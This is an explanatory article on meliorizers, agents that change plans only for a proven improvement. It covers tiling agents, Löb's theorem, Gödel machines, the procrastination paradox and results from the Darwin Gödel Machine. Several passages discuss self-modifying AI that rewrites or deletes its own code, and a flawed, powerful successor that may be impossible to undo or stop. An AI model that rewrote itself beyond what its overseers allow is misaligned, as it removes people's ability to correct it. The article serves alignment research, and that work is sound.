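# Meliorizers: agents that change course only for a proven improvement

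## What is a meliorizer, and why was it proposed?

A meliorizer is an agent that keeps its current plan unless it can prove that a replacement has higher expected utility. A plan's expected utility is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff discussed the rule in a 2013 paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. They wanted a decision rule for an artificial agent that can improve itself or build improved versions of itself. The word comes from the Latin *melior*, "better".

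Suppose a program must get relief supplies to an island and counts each delivered crate as one unit of utility. Its current plan is to ship 100 crates by sea, with a 90 percent chance that they all arrive; otherwise they all sink. The plan's expected utility is therefore 90. The program then considers flying 120 crates, with an 80 percent chance that they all arrive and are otherwise all lost, which gives an expected utility of 0.8 × 120 = 96. If the program can prove from what it knows that flying is better, flying becomes its current plan, and the next proposal has to beat 96. If a third plan would actually be worth 110 but the program finds no proof that it beats flying, the program keeps its plan to fly. The current plan is also the fallback policy, meaning what the agent does if no proposed change is proven good enough.

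Yudkowsky and Herreshoff cared about applying the meliorizer's rule to proposals to replace the agent itself. The rule matters little when the choice is between a ship and a plane.

### Agents that build agents

A successor is an agent that another agent builds, or the agent it becomes by rewriting itself. The two cases are similar, since a program that isn't allowed to edit its own code could build an outside machine to do it. An agent design "tiles" if agents of that design approve successors of nearly the same design, which can approve similar successors in turn, like a repeating pattern on a floor. In *New Research Page and Two New Articles* (2013), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley research nonprofit that released the paper, presented tiling as a key open problem in its research agenda.

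The worry behind it is that a good property of an AI system may not survive the first time the system rewrites itself. Such properties are also hard to secure one at a time. Demski points out in *Understanding Trust*, a more recent treatment, that an argument that one property tiles will rest on other properties of the agent, which have to persist as well. So researchers usually study a whole abstract design, including its decision rule.

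A parent agent cannot work out in advance everything a smarter successor will do, because an agent that could predict those actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. MIRI's *New report* (2015) takes this as the starting point for any theory of how a parent could come to approve a successor. The Vingean principle, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, is that an agent should be able to trust a successor without predicting its exact actions. For example, people who write a chess program stronger than themselves can't name its twentieth move, but they know how it picks moves and have good grounds to expect it to win.

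In the formal models, the parent respects the principle by making only general statements about the successor, of the form "for every action the successor might take". It may prove that the successor's motors never move until a checker has accepted a proof that the movement is good, but it never simulates the successor to find out which movement comes next.

MIRI holds that expected utility maximization, the standard model of a rational agent, fails to reflect this principle. The standard model has the agent work out the consequences of each available action and pick the best. If one of the actions is to build a particular successor, the agent must work out everything that successor will ever do. The formal work therefore uses agents that reason about their successors by proof. MIRI doubts that real systems would base their behavior entirely on proofs, but uses proofs because they are the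 best available model of reasoning in the abstract.

### Löb's theorem

Proofs create a separate difficulty. Suppose that parent and successor reason in the same formal theory T, a set of axioms and inference rules strong enough for arithmetic. The parent knows from the successor's design that the successor acts only after proving in T that the action is good. The parent must still infer "this action is good" from "the successor has a proof in T that this action is good". This inference seems trivial, since the parent also reasons in T and accepts whatever it proves there.

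Write □φ for "there is a proof of φ in T", and T ⊢ φ when T does in fact prove φ. The step the parent needs has the form □φ → φ. The logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that

If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

T proves "if φ has a proof, then φ is true" only for statements φ that T already proves. The soundness schema consists of □φ → φ for every statement φ. A theory that proved its own entire soundness schema would therefore prove every statement, including false ones.

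The argument uses a self-referential sentence L, constructed so that T proves it equivalent to "if L has a proof, then φ". Suppose L has a proof. Then T proves that conditional, and T also proves that L has a proof, because checking a proof is mechanical, so T proves φ. This reasoning can be carried out inside T, so T proves "if L has a proof, then φ has a proof". With □φ → φ, T then proves "if L has a proof, then φ", which is equivalent to L. So L does have a proof, T proves that it does, and φ follows.

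For a single known action, the parent can avoid the problem by proving for itself that the action is good, and the implication then follows trivially. But to do that for everything the successor might do, the parent would have to anticipate the successor's actions and redo its reasoning, which the Vingean principle was meant to make unnecessary. The parent needs general trust in the successor's proofs, and Löb's theorem implies that it can't have this. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

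A parent can prove the soundness of a successor that uses a weaker theory than its own. Each generation then has less to reason with, so the chain of successors eventually ends. The 2013 paper contains constructions that avoid this obstacle, mostly for agents that either reach a goal or don't. It extends them to uncertain environments and expected utility, but the extension is "very crude", according to the paper's abstract. The question of what basic decision rule a self-modifying probabilistic agent should use remained open, and meliorizing is one possible answer.

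### Maximizing, satisficing, meliorizing

Section 8 of the paper compares three rules, in large part by how many options each requires an agent to assess before it may act.

Maximizing means choosing the available option with the highest expected utility, so the agent has to assess every option, which is infeasible outside toy problems. A plan made of 60 yes-or-no choices has more than 10¹⁸ versions. An agent with limited computing power could instead be asked to maximize over ways of using that power, just as a poker player isn't faulted for not seeing the other hands. This is a fairer standard for a bounded agent, but it doesn't make the search much easier, because there are also a great many ways to use limited computing time.

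Maximizing also makes tiling difficult. A maximizing parent may build a successor only if it can prove that doing so scores at least as well as every alternative. Even if the parent knows that the successor will choose the best option the successor can find, it must still prove that this choice, whatever it turns out to be, gives the best score available to the parent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff could not see how to prove that.

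Satisficing means accepting any option whose expected utility reaches a fixed threshold. The agent needs to assess only one option if that option passes. Satisficing also suits a chain of successors. If a successor acts only on options proven to reach the threshold, that guarantee is what its parent has to establish, so the parent need not compare the successor with anything. The only remaining obstacle is the Löbian one.

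The price is waste. In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's example, the threshold is 2×10¹⁵ and the agent has found a plan worth 10¹⁶, five times as much as it needs. The agent could carry out the plan. It could also randomize: a 30 percent chance of carrying out the plan, a 60 percent chance of an outcome worth 0, and a 10 percent chance of an outcome worth −10¹⁶. The average is

0.3 × 10¹⁶ + 0.6 × 0 + 0.1 × (−10¹⁶) = 2×10¹⁵,

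which is exactly the threshold. The mixture passes. Nothing in the rule makes the agent prefer it, but nothing makes the agent prefer the plan either, although the mixture throws away four fifths of the value and carries a one-in-ten chance of disaster.

The agent can waste value even when its threshold is high. Arbital's *Other-izing*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives an example with a threshold of 0.95 and a policy worth 0.98. The agent can still meet the threshold if it mixes in a policy worth 0 with a probability of up to about 3 percent. Raising the threshold further reduces the loss, but whoever sets it needs to know roughly what the agent will be able to find, because no option passes if the threshold is too high.

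A meliorizer assesses two options, its current plan and the proposed one. Nobody has to guess a threshold, because the agent judges each proposal against its current plan, and that standard rises with each swap. An agent that already has the plan worth 10¹⁶ will turn down the mixture, which is worth a fifth as much.

That protection depends on the order in which proposals arrive. A meliorizer whose current plan is to do nothing, which has a value of 0, would accept the mixture as a clear improvement if it were proposed first. This does no harm if the better plan arrives before the agent acts, but once the agent has rolled the dice, it is too late to switch. In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's own example, which involves an asteroid, an early improvement rules out a far larger one.

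The two-option comparison also means that a parent has much less to prove about a successor. It only has to show that the successor beats the current plan. A maximizer had to show that the successor was the best thing it could possibly build, which was the main difficulty. A meliorizer still has to prove more than a satisficer does, because the value of the current plan may be hard to determine.

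### Where the rule came from

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff took the swap rule from the Gödel machine, a design for a self-rewriting program that Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist then at the Swiss AI institute IDSIA, worked out in detail in *Gödel Machines* (2003). The machine starts with two programs. One is an ordinary problem solver that deals with the environment, perhaps a standard learning algorithm and probably far from optimal. The other searches for proofs, using axioms that describe the hardware, the rewards, the utility function, the machine's own initial code, and whatever the designer knows about the environment. Schmidhuber notes that including the machine's own code isn't circular, since a program can contain a smaller program that prints the whole.

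The proof searcher generates pairs, each consisting of a candidate rewrite and a proof. It looks for a proof that switching to the rewrite now has higher utility than keeping the current code. This claim is called the target theorem. If the searcher finds a proof while there is still time to switch at the moment specified in the theorem, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher. Until then, the machine keeps running its current code. In meliorizer terms, the running code is the current plan and the rewrite is the proposal.

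The machine only has to prove which utility is higher, and sometimes it can do this easily without calculating either one. Schmidhuber gives the example of a rewrite that doubles the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines. If the rewrite takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime, one can show that it is worthwhile without knowing how much utility it adds. In another of his examples, the machine's initial solver begins with a long set-up phase that earns nothing, in a world where pressing a lever brings steady reward. With suitable axioms, there is a short proof that the machine should stop setting up and start pressing the lever.

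The target theorem compares the rewrite with leaving the code as it is, which includes anything better the unchanged code might find by continuing to search. Schmidhuber concludes from this that every accepted rewrite is globally optimal. He also describes a relaxed version that replaces "higher" with "at least as high", so the machine changes itself as soon as it can prove that the change will not make things worse. The definition of a meliorizer follows the strict version.

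The main limitation, which Schmidhuber acknowledges, is that even a machine with unlimited computing power must ignore improvements that it cannot prove to be improvements. This follows from Gödel's incompleteness results, by which any consistent formal system of this strength leaves some truths unproven. One can construct environments and utility functions in which the machine never proves a target theorem at all. A machine with limited resources also misses every improvement whose proof is too long for it to find in time. A meliorizer has the same limitations, so it will keep a mediocre plan indefinitely if it cannot prove that another is better.

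A participant suggested the name "meliorizer" at a workshop that MIRI held in April 2013, after the rule already existed. MIRI (2013) had planned the meeting for 3 to 24 April, with twelve people for the first nine days and only Yudkowsky, Herreshoff, Paul Christiano and Mihály Bárász after that. The same four had met the previous November. Both meetings refined the research, according to *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that released the draft in June.

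That draft ran to about 20,000 words, with a few paragraphs on meliorizing near the end. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff proposed it as a candidate but proved nothing about it, so the paper has no theorem that a meliorizer can approve another meliorizer. Arbital's entry lists meliorizing among the "existing but unsatisfactory" rules and expresses doubt that a meliorizer would choose to remain one. The closest thing to a formal tiling argument came a year later in Fallenstein and Soares's *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2014), which does not use the word "meliorizer".

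## How can a meliorizer prove that a successor like itself is an improvement?

Fallenstein and Soares came closest to an answer with a proof for an agent much like a meliorizer. The proof is short and requires the parent to know very little about its successor. But the parent has to assume that whatever the successor proves is true, and Löb's theorem rules this out if the two agents reason in the same theory.

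### The suggester and the verifier

In the model, an agent makes one observation, o, and then takes one action, a, which includes the state in which the agent leaves itself. A robot that lifts its arm and rewrites its planning software has taken a single action. If it lifts its arm but leaves the software alone, it has still chosen a successor, one identical to itself. EU(o, a) is the expected utility of taking action a after observing o, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent only needs a definition of EU(o, a) that it can use in proofs, so it never has to calculate the value.

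The fallback policy gives a default action for each observation. A separate program, the suggester, looks for something better. Nobody has to trust the suggester, because it must hand over each proposed action together with a proof, in a formal theory T, of the target theorem:

EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback(o)).

The verifier checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the proposed action. If the proof is faulty or the suggester gives up, the agent follows the fallback policy.

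Anyone who believes the theorems of T can see that this agent does at least as well as its fallback policy, because it either takes the fallback action or has a proof that its action is no worse. Fallenstein and Soares borrow a phrase from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who wanted a general AI to be "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". Doing nothing is a fallback unlikely to destroy the world, and the suggester is meant to find something beneficial.

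The target theorem requires only "at least as good", so this agent may swap its plan for one of exactly equal value, while Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's meliorizer switches only for a higher value. This agent's fallback policy is also fixed in advance, and an accepted action doesn't automatically become the standard for the next proposal. The standard rises only when the agent builds a successor with a better fallback policy.

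### The proof

Suppose the parent's fallback action is worth 0.4, and the suggester proposes building a successor of the same design, with its own suggester and fallback policy. The successor will next observe either fog or clear sky, with equal odds. Its fallback action is worth 0.4 in fog and 0.6 under a clear sky.

1. Building the successor is worth the average of what the successor's actions will be worth, which is 0.5 × (value of its action in fog) + 0.5 × (value of its action under a clear sky).
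2. If the successor always used its fallback policy, that average would be 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5, which is at least 0.4.
3. The successor departs from its fallback policy only with a proof that the other action is at least as good. Its action is therefore worth at least 0.4 in fog and at least 0.6 under a clear sky.
4. Building the successor is therefore worth at least 0.5, which is at least as much as the parent's fallback action.

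The last line is the target theorem for the action "build this successor", so the verifier accepts it. The successor can make the same argument about its own successor.

No step of the proof mentions the best available action, so the proof still works if there is an option worth 0.95 in fog that neither agent ever finds. The parent also doesn't predict what the successor will do, as the Vingean principle requires. If the successor finds an action worth 0.9 in fog and otherwise keeps to its fallback, building the successor turns out to be worth 0.75, but the parent approved it without knowing that.

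The parent does need to compare the average values of the two fallback policies. The new one may be worse on some days and still pass. For example, 0.2 in fog and 0.6 under a clear sky would still average 0.4. The model also includes a chance that the successor stops working as an agent, perhaps because something in the environment takes it apart. If that outcome is worth 0 and has a probability of 10 percent, the guarantee in the example drops from 0.5 to 0.45. If the probability is above 20 percent, the guarantee drops below 0.4 and the proof fails.

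The argument nearly carries over to the 2013 rule. A successor that insists on "higher" also never does worse than its fallback policy, so building it is worth at least 0.5, which is higher than 0.4. But the entire guaranteed gain of 0.1 comes from the new fallback policy. If that policy were worth 0.4 in both kinds of weather, the parent could prove only that the successor is at least as good, and a strict meliorizer would reject it. To approve it, the parent would have to prove that the successor will find an improvement in at least one kind of weather, which comes close to predicting what the successor will do. So a strict meliorizer can approve a successor that starts with a better plan, but it has trouble approving one that is only better at searching for plans.

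### Where the proof needs trust

Step 3 has a gap. The parent can read the successor's code and prove that the successor either takes its fallback action or has a proof that its chosen action is at least as good as the fallback. But the parent needs the soundness schema for the successor's theory to conclude that the chosen action is at least as good.

If the successor also uses T, Löb's theorem is an obstacle to the proof. If T had the schema for itself, it would prove that every possible action is at least as good as the new fallback action, so the new fallback policy would be the worst possible.

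The parent has trouble ruling out bad actions. Suppose that under a clear sky the successor could take an action worth 0.1, which the parent can prove is worse than 0.6. To be sure that the successor won't take it, the parent must prove that the successor will never find a proof that the action is good. If T is consistent, no such proof exists. But if T proved that even one false statement is unprovable in T, it would also prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T can't do that if it is consistent. So the parent can't rule out that T contains a contradiction and that the successor will find it.

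If both agents use ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, the proof therefore fails, and the parent can't use it to approve even an obviously safe successor. Only this line of argument is blocked, and the parent can still approve some rewrites, such as a simple program that doesn't act on proofs, if it can work out what the program will achieve.

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a LessWrong essay, treats the obstacle as an illusion. Any agent that acts on its own proofs must already believe, outside the logic, that the logic is sound. The essay extends this belief to proofs from any source, including a successor. That seems right for a proof the agent already has. But a parent has to approve its successor before the successor has proved anything, so it must use the belief as a premise when reasoning about future proofs. It then reasons with T plus the belief. If the successor reasons in the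 same way, the parent has to trust T plus the belief, and the same obstacle arises for this stronger system.

### The button that nobody presses

Too much trust also leads to bad decisions, as Fallenstein and Soares illustrate with the procrastination paradox. An agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. Its fallback action is to press the button now, which is worth 1. It could instead wait, and an identical agent would then face the same choice on the next turn.

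The agent reasons that on the next turn it will either press the button or have a proof that waiting is at least as good as pressing. It concludes that the button gets pressed eventually either way, so waiting is also worth 1. Waiting passes the test, so the agent waits. It reasons the same way on every later turn, so it never presses the button. Each turn's agent relies on the next one to press the button, but the argument doesn't show that any of them will.

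If T trusts itself, this reasoning becomes a formal proof with the same steps as the tiling proof above. It may not seem surprising that T proves this falsehood, since an inconsistent theory proves every falsehood. But the informal version requires only enough trust in the successor's reasoning, whatever the details of the formal logic. Fallenstein and Soares point out that a system by Christiano and colleagues, which replaces proofs with probabilities, has almost the same problem.

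An agent that uses ZFC can't justify waiting, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore see the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's solution to the procrastination paradox, and any remedy for the obstacle that lets agents trust their successors more risks bringing the paradox back. More than a decade later, *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) still describes the field as looking for ways to reason about successors "without collapsing into inconsistency or conservatism".

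The informal argument shows only that waiting is as good as pressing, so it fails for a meliorizer, which requires "higher". But if pressing is worth 1/2 on the first turn, 2/3 on the second, 3/4 on the third and so on, the same reasoning shows that waiting is strictly better, and the meliorizer again never presses the button. The stricter rule also doesn't repair the theory T, because if T is inconsistent, it proves that waiting is strictly better even when that is false.

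### Weaker theories and endless sequences

The simplest remedy is to give each successor a weaker theory than its parent's. Let T₀ be ZFC, let T₁ be T₀ plus the soundness schema for T₀, let T₂ be T₁ plus the soundness schema for T₁, and so on. A parent that uses T₇ can trust a successor that uses T₆, and the tiling proof works. The agent can rewrite itself seven times this way, after which it uses T₀ and can't justify another rewrite by the same argument.

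Starting with T₁₀₀₀ would allow a thousand rewrites. Adding a theory above all the numbered ones would let the first agent choose the length of the chain below it, but the chain would still end. The limit also applies to an agent that carries on unchanged, because this model counts it as its own successor. Such an agent can't use the tiling proof to justify an ordinary action and then keep using the same theory.

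Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper describes two ways for a chain of successors to continue indefinitely. One uses an infinite sequence of theories in which each proves the full soundness schema for the next. These theories are consistent but prove some false statements, and an agent using them can put off pressing the button forever. The other adds an unspecified whole number κ to the theory. The parent trusts the successor's theorems after replacing κ with κ − 1, and because no axiom fixes the value of κ, both agents can use the same axioms.

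Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, found a sequence whose theories prove only true statements. Each consists of Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers, plus one more axiom:

Tₙ = PA + "if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent".

For any particular n, a program can check whether n encodes a proof that ZFC is inconsistent. If ZFC is consistent, no n does. So T₅ can run the check for the number 5 and conclude that T₆ is consistent, T₆ can do the same for T₇, and so on without end. The sequence avoids Löb's theorem because PA can't complete the check for all numbers at once, which would amount to proving ZFC consistent.

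A parent that knows its successor's theory is consistent can trust that theory's proofs of statements of the form "for every number k, a mechanical check of k succeeds". If such a statement were false, some k would fail the check, and the theory could prove that failure. If the theory also proved the statement, it would contradict itself. Fallenstein's example is the goal "do not destroy the world", which has this form if a program can check whether the world still exists at any given time.

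A comparison of expected utilities doesn't obviously have this form, but Fallenstein and Soares show how to put it in this form. They split utility into amounts received at successive times and give later amounts less and less weight, so that the total is finite. The weights and amounts must be fractions that a program can compute. An upper bound on the proposed action's utility is its utility up to some time plus the highest possible utility after that. A lower bound on the fallback's utility is its utility up to some other time, with nothing added after that. If the upper bound is at least as high as the lower bound for every choice of the two times, the proposed action is at least as good as the fallback. A program can check each pair of times, so the parent can trust the successor's proof. If the successor follows the stricter 2013 rule, its proof that an action is better also proves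 that the action is at least as good, which the parent can use.

This seems to me the best of the remedies for a meliorizer, though Fallenstein and Soares only sketch the resulting tiling proof. If nobody will ever press the button, no agent in the chain can prove that waiting is as good as pressing, because the theories are sound.

The restriction on statements can be loosened a little. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, credit the logicians Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay with a computable sequence much like Fallenstein's. They report that in such sequences each theory can prove that the next theory's theorems are true when they have the form "for every x there is a y that passes a mechanical check". If the statements take the form "for every x there is a y such that every z passes a mechanical check", no program can list a suitable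 sequence unless the theories prove false statements of that form. An agent's theory has to come from a program, so this limits how much an endless line of successors can trust one another.

### Why the proof fails for a Gödel machine

A full Gödel machine is a suggester-verifier agent whose fallback is to remain the same Gödel machine. In the example with fog and clear sky, the parent's fallback action had a known value of 0.4, so the parent only had to prove a lower bound on the value of the successor. A Gödel machine's fallback includes every rewrite that the unchanged machine would find later, so the machine must also prove an upper bound on its own future success.

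Fallenstein and Soares argue that a Gödel machine can't prove that rewriting itself is strictly better than staying as it is. The machine can't prove its theory consistent, so it can't rule out that its unchanged self will derive a contradiction. From a contradiction it could prove any target theorem, and its suggester might then happen to propose the best possible policy, which no rewrite could beat. If the rewrite is another Gödel machine with the same theory, the Löbian obstacle also prevents the machine from trusting the rewrite's proofs.

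This is not true of every rewrite. In Schmidhuber's lever example, the environment limits what any machine can earn, and the unchanged machine will certainly waste time on its set-up phase. The machine can therefore prove that pressing the lever now is better without assuming anything about consistency, and a program that only presses a lever produces no proofs that the machine would need to trust.

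His example of doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is more doubtful. If the faster machine made exactly the same rewrites as the slower one, only sooner, a step-by-step comparison might be enough. But a faster searcher will also find proofs that the slower one never had time to reach, and act on them. To show that those further rewrites won't do harm, the old machine again has to trust proofs it hasn't seen.

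Schmidhuber's optimality theorem explicitly assumes that the machine's formal system is consistent. People reasoning about the machine from outside can make that assumption, but the machine can't prove it. The theorem therefore supports the claim that any rewrite the machine accepts is a good one, but it doesn't show that the machine will ever accept an interesting one.

Schmidhuber's group knew of the problem but doesn't seem to have published a solution. In *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, Muehlhauser (2013) interviewed a member of the group who was building a Gödel machine. Steunebrink considered the engineering problem of letting a running program inspect itself at any moment solved, but he listed Löb's theorem among the remaining "possible theoretical hurdles" and cited Yudkowsky and Herreshoff.

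Steunebrink later worked on experience-based AI, which does without such proofs. Steunebrink (2017) proposes that a system should change itself in small steps, add to what it has instead of replacing it, rate each change over time and be able to undo it. His objections to proofs go beyond Löb's theorem. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink*, he argues that designers can't describe the environment fully, so a proof may not apply to the situations the system actually meets. *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (2016), a paper from the same project, adds that research on proving changes beneficial neglects the more important question of how a system comes up with a candidate change.

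Judging changes by experience works only if the system can reverse the bad ones. Steunebrink himself had told Muehlhauser that an agent that modifies its own software may be unable to undo the change, and that a flawed but powerful successor may be impossible to stop.

In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) have the machine use a statistical test, instead of a proof, to check each change before accepting it. The user limits the probability that the machine will ever accept a change that isn't an improvement, and the machine divides that probability among its tests. With a limit of 5 percent, for example, the first test could have a 2.5 percent chance of error, the second 1.25 percent, and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5 percent. The parent doesn't have to trust the successor's proofs, so it avoids the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem. But the guarantee covers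 only improvement on the chosen evaluation, and it holds only if the tests are statistically valid.

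## Does accepting each proven improvement lead to good results?

A meliorizer can make only genuine improvements and still get a terrible result. In an example from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper, an asteroid threatens 7 billion people. Suppose the agent's current plan would save nobody, and the agent proves that it would do better to rewrite itself as a program that saves 1,000 people, lets the 7 billion die and makes no further improvements. The agent then makes the swap.

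The harm comes from ending the search for a way to deflect the asteroid. If the new program saved the 1,000 and kept searching, the swap would do no harm. The program that switched its relief supplies from ship to plane could still consider a third plan afterwards, but an agent that rewrites itself can delete the code that considers new plans.

### The Global Optimality Theorem

Schmidhuber had considered the same worry ten years earlier. A Gödel machine accepts the first rewrite it can prove useful. This looks greedy, because the machine might take a small gain and never reach a large one. He responded with the Global Optimality Theorem.

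The target theorem compares the value of the rewrite with the value of keeping the current code. The latter includes whatever further search may find, weighted by probability and allowing for what is lost by the delay. Schmidhuber therefore concludes that if the machine's axioms are consistent, once it has proved the theorem, nothing it could find later is worth waiting for. When people ask what stops a later rewrite from being destructive, he similarly answers that the value of the first rewrite already includes the effects of every rewrite that follows from it.

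In the asteroid case, let p be the probability that the unchanged machine would find a way to save everyone in time. Running the rewrite is worth 1,000 lives. Waiting is worth p × 7 billion lives, assuming that the machine loses its chance to save the 1,000 in the meantime. Waiting is better if

p × 7,000,000,000 > 1,000, or p > 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ (approximately),

which is about one chance in seven million. If the machine's chances are better than that, the target theorem is false. A machine that reasons correctly from true axioms can't prove it, so the machine keeps searching. If it could still save the 1,000 after a failed search, waiting would be worth p × 7 billion + (1 − p) × 1,000 lives, which is more than 1,000 for any p above zero.

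Schmidhuber also expects that many rewrites won't end the search. He imagines an agent with an empty fridge at 8 p.m., when the shops close at 8:30. It has no time to plan the trip in detail, but it can prove that it should set off now and work out the best route later. Limited changes like this are often easier to prove useful than total rewrites. In the asteroid example, the agent would start rescuing the 1,000 and keep searching. The rule doesn't require the agent to keep searching, though. Schmidhuber describes environments where the best policy is to repeat one rewarding action forever, in which case the machine may delete its own proof searcher.

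### What "globally optimal" means

The theorem shows that an accepted rewrite is optimal relative to the machine's utility function, its axioms, its resources and the proof searcher it started with, so the rewrite may not be the best possible program. Schmidhuber gives the example of a machine that has a limited time to find a short round trip through a network, with a reward of 1 divided by the trip's length. Maximizing that reward yields the shortest route "findable within the limited time, given the initial bias", though a much shorter route may exist.

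The theorem doesn't require a good searcher, so two machines with the same goal can face the same asteroid and both act optimally in this sense, although only one has a realistic chance of saving the world. The first has a good searcher with an even chance of finding a full rescue, so it refuses the swap. The second has a poor searcher with a chance of only 10⁻⁸. Waiting would save 70 lives on average, so it correctly accepts the swap, which saves 1,000.

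The machine also compares a rewrite with the average result of searching on, not with each rewrite it might have found. The second machine had one chance in a hundred million of finding a full rescue, so its swap was optimal even if further searching would in fact have found one. In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber makes a more exact claim than the word "global" suggests, which is that no later alternative to the accepted rewrite is "worth waiting for".

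Consistent axioms aren't enough to ensure good results, because they can still be wrong about the world. If the axioms misstate the asteroid's path, a machine may validly prove that its chance of a full rescue is zero when it is actually high, and then make a disastrous swap.

### Estimating the value of further search

One objection is that the machine may be unable to work out p in advance. To justify the swap, it must prove that its future search has less than about one chance in seven million of saving everyone, but the easiest way to learn what a search will find is often to run it. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, extend the optimality guarantee to a class of programs that simulate and rewrite their own code, but they also prove that no single procedure can decide for every rewrite whether it is an improvement.

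If the machine can't put a low enough upper limit on p, it can't prove the target theorem, so it doesn't swap. That is the right result if a full rescue is achievable. If it isn't, the 1,000 die along with everyone else because the machine couldn't prove that waiting was hopeless. The designers could supply axioms that give a probability of future discoveries. The machine could then do the calculation, but the quality of its decision would depend on how good their guess was.

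A simpler meliorizer can compare the proposal with its current plan as written, ignoring anything it might find later, so it doesn't need p. The current plan saves nobody, so the agent swaps and the search ends. The theorem doesn't apply to this agent, because it holds only when future search counts as part of the current plan. Schmidhuber's machine avoids the bad swap by requiring a proof that is much harder to find.

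For the simpler agent, the result depends on the order of suggestions. Suppose its suggester will produce both the program that saves 1,000 people and one that saves all seven billion. If the full rescue comes first, the agent accepts it and then rejects the other program. If the program that saves 1,000 comes first, the agent never considers the full rescue. Order also matters for a Gödel machine, though less directly, because the order in which it searches for proofs affects what it can expect to find before the asteroid arrives.

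No rule can entirely remove this dependence on what the agent considers first, because finding the best plan may take far more computing time than any agent has. If no feasible search could find a plan that saves everyone, saving 1,000 people is the right choice, and the other 7 billion deaths don't show a flaw in the rule. The asteroid case counts against meliorizing only if the agent could have found a better plan and switching to the smaller rescue ended its search.

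### When the suggester knows more than the verifier

Selective suggestions can cause losses even if no swap ends the search. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe a bet on a fair coin that pays $50 on one side (say, heads) and $10 on the other. Its expected value is 0.5 × $50 + 0.5 × $10 = $30, though the 2013 paper prints $25. The suggester has access to the result of the flip and proposes the bet only when the coin has landed tails. The verifier doesn't, so it correctly calculates $30 each time, but the agent always collects $10.

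Yudkowsky and Herreshoff use this case to argue against satisficing, because a satisficer takes the bet whenever its threshold is low enough. The same problem seems to affect a meliorizer, although they don't draw that conclusion. Suppose a meliorizer's current plan brings a sure $20. The agent calculates that the bet is worth $30, so it swaps, and gets $10. Over many rounds, the coin lands heads half the time, and then the suggester stays silent and the agent keeps its $20. The other half of the time it gets $10. It averages $15, less than the $20 it would get by ignoring the suggester.

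The error is to calculate the bet's value without taking into account that the suggester proposed it. Given that the suggester proposes the bet only on tails, a proposed bet is worth $10, and a meliorizer that knew this would refuse. More generally, suppose that the suggester always proposes the bet on tails and proposes it on heads with probability q. A proposed bet is then worth

(50q + 10) / (1 + q) dollars,

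which is more than $20 only if q is above 1/3. So the agent has to know something about how the suggester chooses its proposals. That weakens the main attraction of the suggester-verifier design, in which nobody has to trust the suggester as long as its proofs are valid.

Fallenstein and Soares avoid the problem in their 2014 model by assuming that the agent's action depends only on its observation o. The suggester therefore has no private information, and EU(o, a) already takes o into account. Their tiling proof needs this assumption. In the example with fog and clear sky, the parent reasoned that its successor's action in fog would be worth at least 0.4. If only the successor's suggester knew where the rocks were, and it proposed sailing only when the ship would hit them, each proposal could come with a valid proof and the successor could still average far less than 0.4.

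Schmidhuber's definition of utility gives a Gödel machine similar protection. He defines utility as the expected total of future rewards given the machine's whole state, including anything its proof searcher has stored. If the searcher has recorded that the coin landed tails, the bet is worth $10 by that definition, and a machine with true axioms can't prove that it is worth $30. The protection disappears if suggestions come from a separate system whose knowledge the machine can't read.

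### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Since 2025, several groups have built systems that rewrite their own code and test the results. These systems provide evidence about whether a series of immediate improvements leads to a good result. They aren't strictly meliorizers, because they prove nothing about expected utility, and some deliberately keep versions that score worse than their parents.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a system of the same name that modifies a coding agent, a program that lets a language model read, edit and run code. The language model stays fixed. The system starts with one simple agent and repeats a cycle 80 times. Each time, it picks a parent from an archive of agents, and the parent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The system then tests the modified agent on programming tasks. Any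 version that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The system is more likely to pick a parent that has a high score and few offspring, but it can pick any agent in the archive. Over a run, the best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems in real Python projects, and from 14 to 38 percent on a sample of Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. On the full Polyglot benchmark, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent.

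Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the design removed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version that always modifies the best agent so far is the closest to a meliorizer, because it switches to a new agent only if that agent scores higher. It nearly doubled the starting score on SWE-bench, so accepting only immediate improvements worked fairly well, but it still finished about ten points behind the full system. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which suggests that the gap on Polyglot isn't just luck. The version with no archive did much worse, but it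 doesn't represent a meliorizer well because it builds on its latest change even when that change lowered its score.

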